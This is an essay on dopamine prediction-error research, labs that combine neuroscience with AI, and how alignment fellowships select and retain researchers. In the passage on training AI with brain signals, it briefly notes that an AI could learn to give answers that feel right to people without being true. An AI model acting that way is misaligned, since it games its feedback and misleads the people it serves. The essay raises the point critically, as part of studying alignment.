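If the machine always paid 5, all three learners would settle at 5, so the spread of their predictions carries information that the average leaves out. The last column shows how to look for this in a brain. A single reward should make some neurons fire more and others less, whereas under the standard theory they should all respond in the same direction.

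Dabney and colleagues could check their theory against existing data. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had already recorded from dopamine neurons in mice and published the results in 2015 and 2016. The title of the 2016 paper, *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, stresses what the neurons have in common. The recordings reached DeepMind through a personal connection, which the Harvard Gazette's *Beyond Pavlov* describes. Clara Starkweather, Uchida's doctoral student, met Matthew Botvinick, who directed DeepMind's neuroscience research, at a summer course. Botvinick's group later asked to test its theories on mouse data. "We actually had the relevant data," Uchida said. The recordings and the analysis code are now public.

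In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water, chosen at random on each trial. When the amount was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their background rate and 10 fired significantly below it. To check that this was more than noise, Dabney and colleagues estimated each neuron's neutral point, the amount of water at which its firing neither rose nor fell, separately from two halves of the trials. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.58. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, firing rose in 6 of 16 neurons and fell in 5, so differences between mice can't explain the result.

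In another task, five different mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. If all the neurons shared one prediction, each neuron's response to the 50% odour should have fallen at the same relative point between its responses to the other two. Instead, 10 of 31 neurons were significantly optimistic about the 50% odour and 9 were significantly pessimistic. By chance, about three neurons would have been in either group. A different type of cell nearby, which probably supplies the predictions, showed the same mixture.

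Neurons with a higher share of α⁺ also had higher neutral points, as in the table. This is stronger evidence for the theory than variety alone, which could have many causes. The researchers measured α⁺ and α⁻ by how steeply each neuron's firing changed above and below its neutral point, and the pattern held even within the mouse with the most recorded neurons. From these measurements they reconstructed a distribution of rewards that had several peaks, like the real one. The same calculation did not recover the distribution from a simulation of the standard theory.

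The evidence is good for a study of 40 neurons. Most of them were recorded in different sessions, so the differences in their optimism could in principle have come from a mouse being more hopeful on some days. Dabney and colleagues measured hope by the animals' licking and found no relationship with a neuron's optimism. They did not test whether neurons stay optimistic or pessimistic from one task to the next, or whether stimulating the optimistic ones would change what an animal expects.

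The study also did not establish what causes the asymmetry. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes that it could result from the way neurons scale their responses. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* compares groups of neurons that probably send dopamine to different brain regions. In its simulations, some groups learned accurate predictions while others consistently underestimated reward. If the simulations are right, part of the variation among neurons may reflect different functions in different regions rather than one distribution spread across all the neurons.

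Printed figures would not have been enough for this work, because most papers average the responses of many neurons. Dabney and colleagues note that earlier researchers had seen the variability and treated it as incidental, as measurement error, or as a problem for the theory. A 2003 study co-written by Schultz mentioned it only in a footnote. Researchers seem to need to share more data when a theory makes finer predictions. The theorists of 1996 needed to know when a typical neuron fired, while the DeepMind group needed every trial from every neuron.

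### What a match requires and what it proves

In both cases, the theory assigned a number to each moment, and someone had recordings detailed enough to show whether a neuron's activity followed it. The experimenters also controlled the reward. A valve released a known amount of liquid at a known time, so the theorists knew r and could calculate what the error should be. They did not have to commission the recordings, because Schultz had started by studying movement and Uchida's group had published its data before DeepMind asked for them.

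A match of this kind doesn't show how the brain computes the number. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes accepts that dopamine carries reward prediction errors but suggests that no part of the brain does temporal-difference learning. He proposes that a separate circuit learns to predict the upcoming reward, and that the brain subtracts this prediction from the actual reward. Others doubt that dopamine carries prediction errors. The Transmitter reports that Erin Calipari of Vanderbilt University and others have argued that dopamine may signal novelty or importance, or support learning that works backward from a reward to its causes. The dispute is about what the original data mean, not whether they are accurate. Because the standard theory is exact, its critics can look for situations where their own theories predict something different.

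Theories of learned values don't yet make exact predictions, as the distributional theory does when it gives 2.5, 5 and 7.5 for the machine that pays 0 or 10. Shard theory allows learners with the same reward function to end up with different values, but it doesn't predict how different those values will be. Researchers could test the idea by training copies of one AI model with the same reward function, changing only the situations in which rewards arrive, and measuring how each copy behaves in new situations. But almost any difference between the copies would seem to support the theory unless it specified beforehand how much each reward should strengthen a tendency.

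Byrnes's theory at least gives researchers a place to look, the circuits around the hypothalamus and brainstem. If a mouse repeatedly hears a tone shortly before a companion returns to its cage, the response of its dopamine neurons might move from the reunion to the tone, as it did from juice to light. But that would only show that company acts as a reward in the same way juice does. To test Byrnes's own claim, researchers would have to record from the cells that supply the social reward and find that these cells, too, come to respond to signs of an absent companion. For Approval Reward, they would also have to vary whether the companion was paying attention to the mouse. A mouse can't report what it is thinking, and it may not have Approval Reward at all.

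Experiments on people come closer to the values that interest alignment researchers. Montague describes a game in which an investor can send any part of $20 to a partner. The amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. As pairs of players repeated the exchange, a response in the caudate nucleus, a region that receives dopamine, moved to an earlier point in each round. It also reflected the move the player was planning. This looks like the shift from juice to light, in a setting where trust matters. But the players were also earning money, and the scanner measured blood flow, which can't show that dopamine was responsible.

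Montague's group has also measured dopamine directly in people, using a carbon fibre about 7 thousandths of a millimetre wide at its tip. The volunteers played a betting game while having electrodes implanted for Parkinson's disease or tremor. Researchers could in principle combine such measurements with questions about what a person cares about. But the measurements depend on patients who need brain surgery, and even then researchers don't control how much a kind word is worth to someone. Mineault and colleagues suggest inferring the brain's reward functions partly through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Since several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, researchers would still need recordings to choose between them.

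### Data for a theory of values

The reward is much easier to find in an AI system. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a separate network that has learned from people's judgements to score answers. Its score is the r in the equation, and anyone with the network can read it. They can also read every number inside the model under study without electrodes, and repeat the training with one thing changed, whereas Schultz could not rerun a monkey's life with a different light. Open AI models are therefore better subjects than any animal for studying how a given reward shapes a learner, although most of what they know comes from imitation.

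Several groups have published the models that such work would need. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia language models, each saved at 154 points during training, so researchers can follow an ability or tendency as it develops. That training covers only text prediction. The Allen Institute for AI has also released the later stages of training for its Olmo models, including reinforcement learning, with the training data. The table compares these with what is available on the brain.

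| Kind of data | What researchers can get | What is missing for a theory of values |
|---|---|---|
| Saved training stages | Pythia and Olmo models | The same record for the most capable systems |
| Reward models | Open models and collections of human judgements | The ones that shape leading commercial systems |
| Interpretability tools | Programs that split a model's activity into simpler signals | A way to tell which signals are values |
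| Recordings of neurons | Mouse data from several studies of reward | Rewards other than food and drink |
| Wiring maps | A whole fruit-fly brain and a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | The same detail for a mammal's hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Innate social drives | Studies of hypothalamic neurons in mice | A link from these drives to learned values |

The brain recordings are plentiful but narrow in scope. The files for *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024) total 15.75 gigabytes and include recordings of neurons and data on the animals' licking, faces and bodies. That much data would have been exceptional in the 1990s. But the animals were thirsty mice receiving water as a reward, so a theorist could use the files to refine an account of how animals predict reward but would learn very little about why one animal cares for another.

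Work on social drives has begun to fill that gap. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that become active when an animal is alone, and others that become active when it rejoins its companions. These findings may be the closest Byrnes has to Schultz's early recordings, because they show a clear response in a known place to an event the experimenter controls. Like the burst at the food box, these responses don't come with a theory that predicts their size.

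The most useful AI data are private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their strongest models, which are the numbers set during training that a researcher needs to run a model and look inside it. They also withhold the copies saved during training, the reward models and most of the human judgements used to train those reward models. Outside researchers can send these systems questions and study the answers, which is like watching a monkey reach for food without an electrode in its brain. The companies' own staff can look inside, but outsiders can't check the staff's results on the same model.

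Companies might not have to release everything. The theorists of 1996 worked from three printed figures, and a company could publish a similar figure that plots the rewards a model received during reinforcement learning beside a measure of its honesty at each saved stage. That would reveal far less than releasing the model itself. It would be enough to test a theory that predicted when honesty should rise or fall, but a theory about individual parts of the network would need the kind of access that Uchida's laboratory gave DeepMind.

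## Laboratories where both fields worked together

Schultz's published figures were enough to check the 1996 theory, but somebody first had to come up with it. A joint laboratory can help at that earlier stage, when researchers may not yet know whom in the other field to write to or what to ask for. People who share an office can help each other without knowing this in advance.

### Two newcomers at the Salk Institute

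Terrence Sejnowski led such a group at the Salk Institute in California. Montague, who joined in 1990, calls the group an oddball because it had Howard Hughes money. He describes himself at that point as a converted applied mathematician who had taken a demanding neurobiology course at Woods Hole. Peter Dayan started at Salk in 1991, according to his curriculum vitae, which also lists a first degree in mathematics and a doctorate in physics.

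Dayan brought an algorithm. He had been working with Christopher Watkins, whose 1989 thesis at Cambridge introduced Q-learning, on a proof that the method arrives at correct values. Q-learning is a relative of temporal-difference learning that scores actions as well as situations. After each action, the learner changes that action's score, Q, by a fraction of this error:

r + γ max Q(next state, next action) − Q(current state, action)

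The middle term uses the score of the best action available next. Montague explains the idea with a bug in a cage on a table. Someone opens the cage door, and the bug walks out, wanders off the edge of the table and bumps its head. The last step deserves some blame, but if every route from the door ends in a fall, the decisive mistake was stepping through the door. The first fall lowers only the score of the last step. On later trips the low score spreads to earlier actions, much as the prediction of juice spread back to the light, until it reaches the step through the door.

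The sea-snail study had left Montague looking for the additional input that strengthens a connection between neurons. After he learned Q-learning from his new colleagues, the group saw that a prediction error could be that input. Until then, Montague had no mathematical description of the input, and Dayan's algorithm had not been tied to any particular part of the brain.

The laboratory had given the group a question about the brain's most widely branching systems. That question applies to several chemicals and many species, so the group did not limit itself to monkeys. It built a model of a honeybee around a single neuron, studied by Randolf Menzel and Martin Hammer, that branches across the bee's brain and directs one kind of reward learning. Someone who had only written to Schultz about his monkeys would have had little reason to think about bees. Sejnowski and Kenji Doya worked on a similar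 account of how birds learn to sing.

Dayan left Salk after two years, spent two more at the University of Toronto, and had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by the time the 1996 paper appeared, so at least some of the collaboration was remote. Sharing a laboratory seems to have mattered most while the group was working out what to look for.

This account relies heavily on what Montague recalled in a public lecture almost thirty years later. Others, including Barto and Schultz, reached similar ideas without joining Sejnowski's group. The Salk group combined mathematics with neurobiology, but it had no dopamine recordings of its own and relied on experiments done in Switzerland.

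### The Gatsby Unit

The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit opened at University College London (UCL) in July 1998, a year after the review by Schultz and colleagues, so it can't have caused the dopamine result. But it let researchers work in both fields for a whole career. Dayan joined at the start and stayed twenty years.

The Gatsby unit's first head, Geoffrey Hinton, had a degree in experimental psychology and a doctorate in artificial intelligence. He had left Britain in 1982 because he saw almost no chance there of studying how the brain computes. "You had to pretend to be doing something else," he told Helen Hague, who interviewed him for Times Higher Education at the unit's launch. He came back because David Sainsbury's Gatsby Foundation had pledged £10 million over ten years and nobody would press the unit for quick applications. Hinton thought private money often came with more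 pressure for short-term results than ordinary university funding did. He also expected very intelligent machines to be hundreds of years away.

The Gatsby Charitable Foundation funded the group rather than particular projects. According to the foundation's *Neuroscience*, this core funding covers researchers, shared facilities, technical and support staff, and overheads. The foundation had already used the same model at a plant laboratory in Norwich, and it says that taking a long view lets researchers pursue riskier work. But a scientific advisory board oversees the unit's research, and the foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* mentions a review every five years, the fourth in 2021.

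Times Higher Education reported at the opening that the unit would employ 100 scientists, including Hinton, Dayan, Zoubin Ghahramani and Zhaoping Li. The unit never needed to be that large. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* lists five faculty members, about ten postdoctoral researchers, about fifteen research students and five support staff. Spread over those 35 people, £1 million a year comes to less than £29,000 each. The foundation chose to use Sainsbury's gift to support a small group for a long time rather than a large one briefly. The unit now has about 50 people.

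The unit's most important contribution may be the students it trains. They take a four-year doctorate in computational neuroscience and machine learning, so they learn both subjects before they have a reputation to protect in either. A researcher who changes field at 35, by contrast, has to be a beginner again in front of colleagues.

The unit's own staff are theorists, and they have had to find experimenters elsewhere. Dayan and the experimental neuroscientist Michael Häusser jointly advised a postdoctoral researcher who had earlier used AI to trace the wiring of the mouse retina, according to the researcher's profile at Janelia. In 2015, when it was seventeen years old, the unit moved into the building of the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, an experimental institute where around 200 people now study brain circuits. The unit's offices connect with the laboratories and with rooms for informal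 discussion. Andrew Saxe, who studies learning mathematically, leads a group that belongs to both institutions. Like Sejnowski's group, the unit first brought together people who could do the mathematics of brains and of machines, and only later moved them next door to experimenters.

### DeepMind's neuroscience group

Demis Hassabis, who had worked at the Gatsby Unit, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google DeepMind describes the early company as a mixture of machine learning, neuroscience, engineering and mathematics. One well-known product of that mixture addresses neural networks' tendency to overwrite what they knew about an old task when they learn a new one. According to one theory, the brain avoids this because the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences and the cortex gradually learns from them. Balcombe credits this theory with inspiring "experience replay" in DeepMind's 2015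 Atari-playing agent, which stored past moments of play and kept training on them alongside new ones. If she is right, AI got more from memory research than from dopamine research.

Matthew Botvinick joined DeepMind in 2016 after twenty years in universities, according to iCivics' *Matthew Botvinick*, and became its director of neuroscience research. He was also an honorary professor at the Gatsby Unit, according to Stanford HAI's *Matthew Botvinick*. In the group's 2020 study of dopamine neurons, Will Dabney, who had helped to develop the distributional algorithm, could test it on neurons with colleagues who knew the dopamine literature. Because they worked in a joint laboratory inside a company, they didn't have to wait for a neuroscientist elsewhere to read a machine-learning paper and notice the connection, though they still had to get their recordings from Harvard.

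The group still exists in 2026, led by Kevin Miller and Zeb Kurth-Nelson. In September, Miller's profile on Flashes, a social media app, still gave this as his job. The group's main interest has changed, and it now uses AI chiefly to explain how people and animals behave. One of its methods starts with a simple, readable model of how someone learns from rewards, then replaces the parts nobody understands with small neural networks. Balcombe reports that the method recovered strategies that simpler models had failed to explain, using data from more than 800 people playing a reward-learning game.

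A second method uses a language model to write the theory. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes CogFunSearch, a 2025 system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs, each a possible explanation of how a person or animal makes choices. The system favours the programs that best predict the choices in the data. Scientists can read the resulting theory line by line. Alignment researchers could use something similar to look for the rules behind an AI system's choices, but the DeepMind group developed these tools for psychology and neuroscience.

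Several former members of the company's neuroscience team now work on other things. Botvinick leads research on AI and the rule of law at Anthropic, and Adam Marblestone runs Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up research projects. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone argues that the brain's reward functions, not its architecture, explain its abilities, which is close to Byrnes's view.

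The company around the group has changed as well. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Google's models were late, and it was losing researchers to competitors. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reported that the company had also broken up the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* quotes DeepMind's vice president of research, Pushmeet Kohli, as saying that the past nine years' strategy of giving every project a concrete scientific goal had "evolved". None of this directly concerns the neuroscience group, but the group has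 no protection comparable to the ten-year pledge that the Gatsby Unit had from a charity if Google's priorities change again.

### How long it took to learn the other field

Montague recounts his own history and Sutton's in his lecture, and Neurotree's entry *Kevin J. Miller* lists the people who trained Miller. These sources and the careers of Dayan and Botvinick suggest how much time a researcher needs to become useful in both fields.

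| Researcher | First field | Time in the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton | Psychology degree at Stanford | Doctorate in computer science, then a career in it |
| Peter Dayan | Mathematics, then a doctorate in physics | 2 years at Salk, 3 in brain science at MIT, 20 at UCL |
| Read Montague | Applied mathematics | A course at Woods Hole, two postdoctoral posts, then a career in neuroscience |
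| Matthew Botvinick | Medicine, then a doctorate in psychology and cognitive neuroscience | Joined DeepMind in 2016, and has since moved to Anthropic |
| Kevin Miller | Neuroscience, with Botvinick and the experimenter Carlos Brody | Now at DeepMind, after working with two experimenters at UCL |

Sutton studied psychology for a full undergraduate degree and still drew on it when he and Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. Dayan moved back and forth between the fields, and between Salk and MIT he spent two years with Hinton in Toronto's computer science department, which must have kept his machine learning fresh. Montague needed only a course to get started, but he also had Dayan to teach him the algorithms. All of these people succeeded, and others may have spent just as long and discovered nothing. Still, no one in the table learned the second field in the few months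 that a typical alignment fellowship lasts.

### Astera's two programmes

The Astera Institute in Emeryville, California, where Byrnes is a research fellow, has the most explicit plan today to build a joint laboratory. Jed McCaleb, who made his money in cryptocurrency, founded the institute in 2020 with his wife, the biologist Seemay Chou.

In December 2025, Astera (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for neuroscience under Doris Tsao, known for working out how neurons represent faces. Two months later, McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, promised "over $1 billion" over the coming decade for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do tasks as well as people can. His wording left it unclear whether this included the $600 million, but a Forbes article, republished as QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants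 To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), reports that the two sums are separate. The total is at least $1.6 billion, or about $160 million a year if Astera spends it evenly. That is dozens of times what the Gatsby Unit received each year, even after adjusting for inflation, and nearly two thirds of the $2.5 billion endowment reported in Built In SF's *Astera*.

George, who leads the AI side, trained as an electrical engineer. He co-founded two brain-inspired AI companies, Numenta and Vicarious, and came to Astera from DeepMind. He hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. He prefers a charity to a start-up because people at a start-up have to worry about the next demonstration to attract investors. Hinton similarly preferred Sainsbury's money in 1998.

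The plan is for experiments and engineering to inform each other. Tsao's team will fit mice with small brain implants and record their neurons during activities such as running through a maze. The team hopes to use these recordings to build a library that links patterns of activity to particular perceptions and actions. Tsao suspects that the brain combines a limited set of elements by rules, as a language combines words. If she is right, her team should be able to write a new combination into an animal's brain and predict what the animal will perceive. George's team will build AI systems on the same principles and run them in varied situations, where failures should suggest new experiments. Astera intends to extend the recordings to monkeys and people, and to publish its work openly and outside traditional journals.

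This would be a closer partnership than the one behind the dopamine result. The Salk theorists had to find an experiment that someone else had done for other reasons, whereas George could ask for one. Tsao's hypothesis could also fail clearly, if the new combinations produced nothing or the wrong perception. But the hypothesis is about perception and thought, and an animal can perceive an apple without caring about others.

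Alignment is one of Astera's aims, but a small part of what its neuroscientists plan to do. Astera's *Neuro & AGI* divides the work into neuroscience, brain-inspired AI and AI safety, and warns of a real risk that AI could destroy what people care about. McCaleb's announcement mentions "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". The December announcement mentions alignment only in passing, as a possible benefit of AI that thinks more like people. Astera's *Neuro*, which sets out the neuroscience programme, is mostly about consciousness and doesn't mention alignment, though it includes one question that an alignment researcher might ask, how the self acquires motivations.

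Astera houses its safety work separately. Its *AI Safety* names Simplex as the institute's largest effort in that area. Simplex is developing a theory of how artificial and biological networks organise information internally, and it uses geometry to look for the structures behind a model's abilities. It is applying the theory to leading AI systems but is only "beginning to bridge" its findings to neuroscience. A common theory of internal structure might help researchers find an AI system's values, if they knew what values looked like, but it would not explain how the system came to have them.

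### Faster or safer?

A laboratory like Astera's could advance AI's capabilities more than its safety. McCaleb says he wants to accelerate AGI development, and most of George's research programme concerns abilities that would make a machine more capable at any task: adapting continuously to a changing world, working out which actions earned a rare reward, and organising memories for easy retrieval. Open publication would make the methods available even to companies with no interest in the safety work.

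Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows what reward function to give a brain-like machine. If he is right, a laboratory that copied the learning part of the brain first would have a powerful learner and no safe way to train it.

McCaleb replies that today's models are alien and that people would have a better chance of understanding an AI that worked more like a human brain. This is not very convincing as it stands, because researchers with access to an AI model can already see far more of its activity than of any human brain's. Also, people understand one another mainly because they share many motives, and a machine could have a human-like memory without any of those motives.

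Astera's better argument is that some routes to advanced AI are probably safer than others. If its researchers found that one brain-like approach was much more or much less dangerous than the alternatives, they could influence which approach others pursued. To do that, they would have to measure danger as carefully as performance, and do so before others had copied the approach. Astera also says it considers possible harms before it releases code or results, which is hard to reconcile with the neuroscience programme's promise to do everything in the open.

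The dopamine case suggests the risk may be smaller than it looks, because machine learning gained little that anyone can identify from the discovery that dopamine neurons carry prediction errors. If Astera's discoveries have as little effect on engineering, they won't speed up AI much, but unfortunately they won't do much to align it either.

### Who is working on values?

The newest laboratories bring the two fields together in one building. Harvard's Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence chose 16 graduate fellows in 2026, bringing its total to 63 (John, 2026, *Kempner Institute Announces Recipients of 2026 Graduate Fellowships*). Six of the 16 are in computer science and five in neuroscience. The institute supports them up to the fourth year of graduate school and gives them mentors and computing power, so they could learn both fields as thoroughly as the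 Gatsby Unit's students do. One fellow, Valerie Costa, wants to make brains and AI systems easier to interpret, and another, Hadi Khalaf, works on building reliable AI from imperfect supervision. Both subjects matter for alignment, but none of the 16 describes their research as alignment or proposes to study where values come from.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) brings neuroscientists, computer scientists and clinicians together to build a detailed model of the human brain from ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them while scanners record where and when their brains are active. The project's goals are to understand the brain and treat its disorders. Its recordings might one day be useful to people who train AI on brain data, but no alignment researchers help choose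 the experiments.

Some researchers hold two jobs instead of working in a joint laboratory. Kim Stachenfeld works at DeepMind and teaches at Columbia University, according to The Transmitter's *Kim Stachenfeld*. Blake Richards has posts at Google and McGill University, according to *NeuroAI Workshop 2027* (2026). This arrangement costs much less than a new institute and gives one person regular contact with colleagues at both workplaces.

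AI companies also employ neuroscientists to study models. One DeepMind scientist, who used to work on human memory, now investigates how language models learn from examples in a prompt, and studies the models much as a neuroscientist studies a brain. This background suits interpretability teams, which work out what happens inside AI systems and can apply the methods of neuroscience to private models that outsiders can't open. These teams don't have animal labs, however. A team with an idea about how social rewards become values could test it on a model, but would need a university partner to test it on an animal.

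A brain-signal laboratory may offer the closest thing to a shared question. Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology and co-founder of Zander Labs, develops devices that use brain signals to read a person's mental state from outside the skull, with no effort from the person. Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here's how* presents his plan to train AI with a continuous stream of these signals instead of occasional ratings. He calls it the only promising technology that could really solve alignment.

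Zander is one of the few experimenters who have taken on alignment as their own problem, but his claim goes too far. A brain signal might reveal a person's dislike of an answer sooner and more accurately than a rating would, but an AI could still learn to produce answers that feel right to the person whether or not they are. Byrnes described the same problem with lies that nobody catches, and a faster signal doesn't remove it. Zander also asks how a machine can find out what a person wants at a given moment, which leaves open how the machine comes to care about it.

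None of these laboratories yet has alignment researchers and experimental neuroscientists working together on how a learner acquires its values. Astera could start most easily, since it already funds people in both fields. Byrnes is trying to explain how circuits near the base of the brain give rise to sympathy and pride, and Tsao's team is mapping how the brain keeps track of objects.

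## What alignment fellowships supply and what they lack

A joint laboratory needs people who know both fields, and the Gatsby Unit takes four years to train each of them. Most newcomers to alignment get far less time. Fellowship programmes pay them to do supervised alignment research for a fixed period, usually three or four months, and the organisers hope they will stay in the field.

### From application to placement

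MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), one of the largest programmes, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, according to its *Summer 2026*. Applicants fill in a form, write two long answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do empirical research then take one or two tests of research taste and programming, and the programming test can last five hours. Applicants who pass this stage choose among research agendas, called streams, each led by one or more mentors. Mentors rank the applicants, often after interviews, and applicants rank the streams. MATS uses both rankings to make its offers.

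According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work full-time for 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when they get stuck. Fellows hand in a research plan halfway through and give a talk at the end. Those with a strong project and their mentor's support can then apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply succeed. The rest look for jobs, apply for grants or go back to their universities.

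Principles of Intelligence runs a smaller fellowship under the organisation's old name, PIBBSS. It recruits researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature or society and pairs them with alignment mentors. The Anthropic Fellows Program provides mentors from the company, but Anthropic expects fellows to work mainly with open models and public tools.

| | MATS | PIBBSS fellowship | Anthropic Fellows |
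|---|---|---|---|
| Latest cohort | January to April 2027 | November 2026 to February 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Length | 12 weeks | About 3 months | 4 months |
| Place | Berkeley or London | Cape Town | Berkeley or London |
| Stipend | $1,600 a week, plus housing | $3,000 a month, plus housing | $3,850 a week in 2026 |
| Intended for | All backgrounds | PhD students and postdoctoral researchers | Strong Python programmers |
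| Expected result | A research talk | A research talk | Public work, such as a paper |

None of the three is only for neuroscientists. PIBBSS comes closest, since it names neuroscience among the fields it wants. MATS divides its work into seven tracks and Anthropic into five, and neither has a track for neuroscience. Both accept people with no experience of machine learning, but such people may find it hard to get in. An unsigned analysis of MATS's summer 2026 selection, when about 2,200 people applied for some 120 places, gives the formula for ranking empirical applicants:

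score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The programme counts an applicant's research score in full if their experience is directly relevant to the chosen streams, but multiplies it by 0.6 if the experience is "distant". A neuroscientist with a perfect 10 for research could get the same credit as a machine-learning student with a 6. Half of the technical score also depends on machine-learning engineering. These rules are a sensible way to find people who can finish a machine-learning project in 12 weeks, but they will tend to reject the people who would bring most from another field.

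### What became of the fellows

The clearest figures on neuroscientists come from the first PIBBSS fellowship, in 2022. In their review, the organisers say that about 4 of the 20 fellows came from neuroscience or computational cognitive science and about 2 worked on brain-inspired AI or digital minds. They judged that at least 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress. One project that particularly excited them was about how brains shape their own rewards, a question close to Byrnes's.

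Less of this work reached other researchers than the organisers had hoped. They suspected that academic incentives were partly to blame, because fellows sometimes waited to publish a paper when a forum post would have let others criticise the idea sooner. Projects on the theory of minds and agents went more smoothly because fellows could use concepts they already had. Applying ideas from biology to current AI systems was harder, and most of the fellows who managed it already knew machine learning.

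In 2023 the organisers recruited more experienced people, typically near the end of a doctorate or just past it. Nora and Dusan, who ran the programme that year, describe a project by Nischal Mainali, who studied language models with methods that neuroscientists use on large populations of neurons. After the three-month programme, one fellow told them that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some may be useless for understanding AI systems. Of the 12 projects that PIBBSS lists for 2024, only Jan Bauer's, on how language models learn from examples in a prompt, took an explicitly neuroscientific approach.

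PIBBSS now has more than 73 alumni. If a fifth of them came from neuroscience, as in 2022, that is about 15 people in five years. Alumni have gone on to government, AI safety laboratories, academia and independent research, but these categories are too broad to show how many of the neuroscientists stayed in alignment.

Larger programmes report high retention. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security. Chris Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* and estimated that around 80% were still in AI safety, though he calls the result directional. These figures depend heavily on whom the researchers can reach. When MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 72 people replied, or 46% of the total. Richards reports that 78% of those who replied were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently.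 The share among all the alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others was doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were.

A high share would not show that the fellowship was responsible. People who apply already care about alignment, and many might have entered the field without help. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its fellows what they might have done otherwise, and 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor. According to MATS, 78% in the 2024 survey said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" could cover almost any degree of doubt.

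Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Chance probably decided between applicants with such close scores, so a later difference in their careers would be good evidence of the programme's effect. Researchers could check from public profiles who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Most cohorts are too small for one programme to do this alone, so several would have to pool their applicants.

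Some organisers doubt that such a study would measure what they care about. One who has worked with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, replied that the three best participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison near the cut-off would leave those three out. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme. Both could be right. The comparison might be easier to interpret for neuroscientists, because a rejected neuroscientist probably goes on studying brains, whereas a rejected machine-learning student may join an AI safety group anyway. The PIBBSS organisers believed they had made a significant difference to 12 of their 20 fellows in 2022, largely because many had hardly encountered alignment before.

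### What three months can teach

A scientist can learn the main tools and vocabulary of alignment quickly. Before the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS ran a six-week reading group on AI risk, which the organisers found worked better than expected for people from distant fields. Technical machine learning was harder to teach. Even so, Matthew Clarke came to the 2024 programme from biomedical research and found a pattern in how the signals inside a language model occur together, which researchers had often treated as independent. He needed only access to a model and the data skills he already had, with no animals or new recordings.

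Fellows also make contacts quickly. One fellow in 2023 counted about ten actual or potential collaborators and about 30 people they would feel comfortable asking about research. In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 24 with professional connections. The respondents volunteered and were probably the more enthusiastic alumni.

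Learning to run an experiment takes longer. Schultz's group spent years working out which part of the food-box task made the neurons fire. An alignment researcher who spends a summer among neuroscientists can watch a recording and help analyse it, but would struggle to design an experiment, train the animals and rule out other explanations in that time.

Newcomers also can't easily judge which published results to trust. Before 2020, a newcomer would have had little reason to doubt the papers that treated the differences between dopamine neurons as noise. Experienced researchers learn which methods produce false results and which odd findings recur, partly by having their own experiments fail. A MATS mentor who gives an hour a week has 12 hours to pass this on.

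The people who connected reinforcement learning and neuroscience had much longer than alignment fellows do. A twelve-week fellowship is about a twentieth of the five years Dayan spent at Salk and MIT, and even the longest MATS extension brings the total to only about 15 months. Neuroscience programmes that combine theory with experiment also allow more time. The Kavli Institute at Columbia University appoints graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to such work for two to four years.

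### Why programmes stay short and broad

Programmes have good reasons to keep fellowships short. In his replies to the audit, MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, argues against a randomised trial. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters. He also says that mentors are unpaid volunteers and scarcer than strong fellows, and that the best mentors insist on choosing whom they work with. Longer fellowships would raise similar problems, because they would take more of mentors' time and produce trained people more slowly.

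Short programmes also let organisers try out many people, which matters because it is hard to tell early on who will do well. The audit cites a senior researcher's later assessment of 60 junior AI safety researchers. Of the two who did best, one had first been rated "somewhat above average" and the other "below average". A programme that had chosen only two people for long fellowships based on those first ratings would probably have missed both.

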